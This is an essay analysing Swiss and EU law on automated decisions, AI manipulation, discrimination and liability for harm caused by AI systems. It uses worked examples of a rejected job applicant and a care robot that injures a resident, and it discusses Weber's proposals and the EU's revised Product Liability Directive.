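An automated decision is one that a system makes about a person without human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

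Swiss law is more permissive. Article 21 of the revised Data Protection Act allows automated decisions, but the company or authority must tell the person about them. On request, it must let the person give their view and have a human review the decision. Under Article 25, people can also ask about the logic behind the decision. The duties under Article 21 do not apply if the person expressly agreed to an automated decision, or if the decision concerns a contract and gives the person what they asked for.

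Both laws leave a large gap because these rules do not cover decisions that a human makes with the software's help. Austria's data protection authority banned the employment service's system in August 2020, but a court overturned the ban that December. The dispute was mainly about whether the data processing had a sufficient legal basis, but the court also considered whether the procedure was fully automated and found no proof that staff had adopted the forecasts without questioning them. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That ruling does not bind Swiss courts.

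Data protection law also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, Weber goes further and, drawing on the legal scholar Christian Djeffal, reads Article 22 as requiring a full assessment of a system's good and bad effects. This reading is generous, since no such assessment appears in the article's text. But requiring one is an attractive policy, because it would make organisations examine how their staff use a system as well as how the software works.

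### Does data protection law mainly need applying?

Weber considers data protection law already well developed. He would accept some refinements, but thinks that in many cases the existing rules need to be applied, not supplemented. The Digital Society Initiative broadly agrees, and says algorithmic systems raise no fundamentally new questions about processing personal data.

The problems that Braun Binder and colleagues found in the Swiss rules only partly support Weber. They write that it remains largely unclear what a company must do to meet its duty to inform people about automated decisions. Courts and the data protection authority can clarify this by applying the Act, as Weber expects, and the EU court's 2025 ruling shows how.

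Other problems are real gaps in the law. Data protection law covers only personal data, so it does not apply to police software that forecasts crime by place and time. It also does little to ensure that training data is representative, and the principle of collecting as little data as possible may even work against this. According to the paper, Swiss law did not make clear what legal basis the police would need for facial recognition or how reliable the software would have to be. Weber's confidence is therefore justified for the duties to inform people, but not for surveillance or the quality of training data. The weakness on training data is awkward for him, since poor data is a common cause of the discrimination he worries about most.

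### Manipulation

Weber is confident that Swiss law can handle manipulation, relying largely on Braun Binder and colleagues, who describe several weaknesses in the law but still judge it flexible enough. If a false statement concerns no particular person and does not affect competition, there is hardly any legal remedy. The law on unfair competition covers misleading commercial information, but often nobody enforces it. There is also very little case law on manipulation without falsehood, such as an online shop designed to make customers think they have no choice. Protection is stronger for referendums, where authorities may correct serious misinformation before the vote and a court can annul the result in extreme cases.

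"Flexible" here means that judges could extend the law, not that it already protects people. Weber trusts judges to do this for manipulation but doubts it for discrimination, and he does not explain the difference. His objection to the EU's ban was more convincing, because the draft's wording might have covered even ordinary advertising. EU lawmakers kept the ban but limited it to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Digital Society Initiative suggests a milder remedy, a right for consumers to withdraw from purchases they made because of manipulation.

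### An illustration: the rejected applicant

Suppose one of the 30 women in the earlier example applied to a private company in Switzerland, and its software rejected her without human involvement. The table shows how Swiss law, as it stood in September 2023, would apply to her.

| What she wants | Existing law | What the proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
| To know that software decided | The company must tell her, unless she expressly agreed to an automated decision | A label on the system, even if a human makes the final decision |
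| To know why | She can ask about the logic of the decision | An explanation she can understand, including the main criteria |
| A fresh look | She can give her view and ask for a human review | Enough information to challenge the decision effectively |
| To claim discrimination | The Gender Equality Act covers hiring, including indirect discrimination | Weber's general law, which could also cover age or origin |
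| To prove it | She must prove discrimination in hiring herself | A reversed burden of proof, from the Digital Society Initiative |

The Gender Equality Act already makes discrimination easier to prove in disputes over pay, promotion and dismissal, but not over hiring. The Digital Society Initiative's proposal in the last row would therefore help applicants at the stage where companies are most likely to use software to sort large numbers of people.

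Her position would be worse if a recruiter had glanced at the software's ranking and approved it. The special rules on automated decisions would probably not apply, and she might never learn that software had ranked her. A labelling duty would help her find that out. But even with a label and a clear explanation, she would know only that her career gap counted against her. To find out that the same rule rejected 30 women and 5 men, she would need the company's figures, and none of these proposals clearly gives her a right to see them. Weber's proposed duty to look for bias would at least make the company calculate them, so lawmakers who adopt it should also decide who gets to see the results.

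## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm

Weber is certain that Swiss liability law needs improvement. His 2022 article starts with road traffic because the public debate is largely about who must pay, and who might be prosecuted, when a self-driving car hurts someone. The article spends only about two pages on liability, and most of the ideas in them come from his earlier work on digital contracts and connected devices.

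### Software under a law written for objects

Under the Swiss Product Liability Act, in force since 1994, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. According to Legalease's *Product Liability* (2025), a guide for lawyers, the Act covers death, injury and damage to things that people use mainly in private life. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

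Weber's main concern is that these rules apply to physical goods, not to services or software. When software is built into a machine, the machine is a product and bad software makes it defective, so the gap matters mainly for software sold separately. If a hospital buys a scanner from one firm and a program to read the images from another, and a wrong reading harms a patient, the program may not count as a product, which would leave the second firm outside these rules.

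Weber reports growing support in Switzerland for treating separate control software as a product or part of one. He cites the liability scholar Walter Fellmann, who would apply the Act to all software. That would still leave open how to treat AI that a company provides as an online service, and Weber notes that the EU had yet to decide how to classify digital services.

Even if software is a product, a court must decide when it is defective. Under the Act, a product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety people are entitled to expect, judged as of when it went on the market. Suppose a program misses 2 of every 100 tumours, while experienced radiologists miss 5. A patient whose tumour it missed will say it failed, and the developer will answer that it is safer than a doctor. Weber says the concept of a defect needs clarifying for AI but doesn't propose a test. Comparing the program with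 similar programs available at the time seems better than comparing it with doctors, because developers would otherwise have little legal reason to improve a program once it outperformed people.

### Risk spheres

Weber wants to allocate liability by "risk spheres", with lawmakers assigning each risk to the party in the supply chain best placed to answer for it. He thinks this will usually be the manufacturer, who can control the danger through careful programming. But he adds that the manufacturer has less control over a system that keeps learning from use after it is sold.

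Weber developed the idea of risk spheres for contracts. *Contractual duties and allocation of liability in automated digital contracts* (Weber, 2016) addresses who is liable when software carries out an agreement. His 2022 article cites, for the risk spheres themselves, his 2018 piece on smart contracts, which are agreements that a program performs automatically. Suppose a connected fridge orders 40 litres of milk instead of 4. The mistake falls in the owner's sphere if the owner entered the wrong number, in the manufacturer's if the fridge misread its own sensor, and in the shop's if the shop's system garbled the order.

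By 2019, Weber had already set out much of what he would write about AI liability in 2022. In 2017 he published an article on liability in the Internet of Things and another that asked whether the digital world needs a new liability law. In *Liability for cybersecurity breaches and IoT*, a talk in Geneva, Weber (2019) listed risk spheres and the "cheapest cost avoider" under contract liability. For harm outside contracts, he pointed to the distinction between goods and services and to the many companies involved in a connected device. His possible remedies included a new definition of the duty of care, shared responsibility, certification, and voluntary or compulsory insurance.

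Risk spheres work less well for accidents than for contracts. Companies in a supply chain can agree in advance who will bear which risk and set their prices to match. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has agreed to nothing, and can't tell whether the fault lay in the sensor, the software or the maintenance. Risk spheres are a sensible way for companies to divide the cost among themselves, but the victim needs one easily identified party who must pay in full and can then recover the other companies' shares from them.

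Weber's point about learning systems is also weaker than it looks. A manufacturer loses some control when its product learns in use, but it chose to sell a product that learns. It could have switched learning off, limited what the system can learn or monitored it after delivery. If liability shrank along with control, manufacturers would have a reason to give up control. The Digital Society Initiative is stricter and says manufacturers should be liable for the safe further development of their products.

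### Two defences, and the stretching of Article 55

Weber names two ways a manufacturer may escape liability. It can show that the customer changed the system improperly, because the Act exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It can also use the development risk defence, which applies if nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

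A victim whose claim fails under the Product Liability Act may still have one under Article 55 of the Code of Obligations, which makes employers liable for harm their staff cause at work unless they prove that they took all the care the circumstances required. The Federal Supreme Court applied Article 55 to a manufacturer in its 1984 *Schachtrahmen* ("manhole frame") decision, ten years before the Act came into force. A lifting loop had torn out of a concrete frame, and the falling frame injured a worker.

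The manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that it had carefully chosen, instructed and supervised its staff. According to the International Comparative Legal Guide's *Product Liability 2024*, it must also organise the work properly and inspect the finished product. The guide calls this case law "rather apodictic", meaning the court asserted the rule more than it argued for it. The court added that if inspection can't reveal a fault, the manufacturer must choose a design that makes the fault practically impossible. Article 55 still formally depends on a lack of care, but a manufacturer can rarely prove that it was careful enough.

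Weber thinks courts could apply Article 55 to AI by analogy, but he does not say what the analogy would be. A court could treat an AI developer like the maker of the concrete frame, which would be a small change. Or it could treat the AI system itself as the helper, so that whoever uses it would be liable for the harm it causes, as an employer is for an employee. That would be a much larger change, because it would extend the rule from manufacturers to every business that uses AI.

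### An illustration: the care robot

Suppose a private care home in Switzerland buys a robot that helps residents out of bed. The robot adjusts its movements to the people it lifts. For months most of them are fairly strong, so it learns to lift faster. It then lifts a frail woman of 84 too quickly, and she falls and breaks her hip.

She could sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act. The robot is a physical machine, so the argument about software doesn't arise. The manufacturer would say that the robot lifted slowly when it left the factory and that the defect came later. Her best reply is that the robot was defective from the start, because it could learn a dangerous speed and nothing in its design prevented that. The development risk defence would probably fail, since engineers have long known that learning systems can pick up unwanted behaviour.

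Article 55 would lead to a similar argument. A final inspection would have found nothing wrong, and in such cases the 1984 decision requires the manufacturer to choose a safer design, which here would mean a speed limit that the robot can't unlearn.

Her best claim against the care home is for breach of contract. Article 97 of the Code of Obligations, on which Weber has co-written a standard commentary, presumes that the home was at fault unless it proves otherwise. If staff had noticed the robot getting faster and done nothing, the home would have to pay. If they had followed the manual and watched the robot properly, it probably would not. She would then depend entirely on winning a technical argument against the manufacturer, which has the design files and knows far more about the robot than she does.

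### Weber's two options

Weber lists two possible reforms from the EU debate. The first is strict liability in particular sectors for those who make or use AI systems. The second is general strict liability combined with compulsory insurance. Both would go further than the Product Liability Act, because the victim would not have to prove a defect. It would be enough that the system's dangers led to the harm.

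The 2022 article does not choose between the two options. It predicts a mixture of general and sector rules, which could include either. Weber has not clearly settled the matter since. His publication list contains no later title on AI liability, though his 2026 monograph covers AI and the law more broadly. His more recent work on corporate liability deals with supply chains and a Swiss draft law on sustainable business.

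Swiss road traffic law shows how the first option works. The keeper of a car must pay for harm the car causes in operation, with few exceptions, and must insure against it. The victim can claim directly from the insurer. A similar rule for care robots would let the woman claim from the home without proving that anyone made a mistake, and the home's insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If parliament made manufacturers liable instead, she would claim from the manufacturer. If it had passed no rule for the care sector, existing law would apply to her claim.

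General strict liability would close that gap, because she could claim in any sector, and compulsory insurance would make it likely that someone could pay. But lawmakers would have to define an AI system, and any broad definition would cover spam filters as well as surgical robots. Insurers would also have to price risks they have little data on.

The Digital Society Initiative's position paper rejects general strict liability for operators, the people and organisations that use an AI system. It proposes examining strict liability sector by sector, so that lawmakers can match it to each sector's safety rules. Weber does not specify who would be liable under his second option, so the paper's position conflicts with it only if he means operators.

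The Initiative could have given a stronger reason for its position. Suppose nurses in a care home cause six falls a year, two of them through carelessness, while robots doing the same work would cause three. The home would have to compensate two residents if it used nurses, but three if it used robots under strict liability for operators. General strict liability could thus discourage homes from buying robots, even though they would cause half as many falls. But every resident hurt by a robot would be compensated, whereas four of the six hurt under the nurses' care would not. One way to compensate everyone hurt by robots without discouraging homes from buying them is to make the manufacturer strictly liable, since it could spread the cost over all its customers.

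The Initiative also wants the Product Liability Act updated, with a defence for manufacturers if others have improperly interfered with the product. It suggests requiring official approval before the sale of risky systems that interact with their surroundings, such as care robots. The authority would review the approval as the system developed. Such a review might have caught the rising speed before the woman fell, which compensation rules cannot do directly.

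Weber's two options also leave out a middle option that was already under discussion. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for a regulation on liability for operating AI systems, which the book *Liability for AI* takes as its starting point. Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, and liability for presumed fault for operators of other systems. A care home could then check an official list of high-risk systems to see which rule applied to it, without waiting for a separate law on care.

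### The EU's new product liability law

The EU has since answered several of Weber's questions. Its revised Product Liability Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024 and replaces a directive almost 40 years old, according to SKW Schwarz's *Product Liability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

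The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or online. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer can no longer argue that the product was safe on delivery if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The EU is therefore stricter on learning systems than Weber's remark about reduced control would suggest.

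The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the woman with the broken hip lived in Munich and her claim was plausible, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology still made proof excessively difficult, she would only have to show that a defect was likely, and the manufacturer would have to disprove it. Manufacturers can still use the development risk defence, although member states may restrict it.

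Her claim against the care home would be no easier, because the directive does not cover operators as such. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

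The withdrawal matters most for people who suffer discrimination or purely financial loss because of AI, since the Product Liability Directive covers neither. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. An applicant wrongly rejected by software therefore cannot claim compensation under it. Discrimination is Weber's main worry about AI, but his discussion of liability has the same limit because it is mainly about extending product liability.

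### Switzerland after the EU reform

Swiss product liability law still follows the model of the EU's old directive. In the July 2024 issue of *Jusletter IT*, which also carried an article by Weber on AI and data protection, the law professor Isabelle Wildhaber wrote that Swiss scholars agree that both the Product Liability Act and the Product Safety Act need revision. The University of St.Gallen's *AI product liability* (2025) noted that Switzerland's course on AI remained unclear even after the government's announcement in February 2025. The government promised a draft law by the end of 2026 and named transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision as main subjects, but not liability. Lagger, Chammah and Schellhas (2026) write in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that Switzerland has no comprehensive AI legislation.

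A Swiss manufacturer that sells the same care robot in Munich and Zurich will therefore soon face two sets of rules. An injured resident in Munich will get help obtaining evidence and proving a defect, and the manufacturer will not be able to defend itself by showing that the robot moved slowly when it left the factory. An injured resident in Zurich will have to persuade a court to interpret the old Act generously. Weber expected Switzerland to draw on the EU's work on liability. Copying much of it would add little burden for Swiss exporters, because they must already meet the stricter standard for their EU customers.
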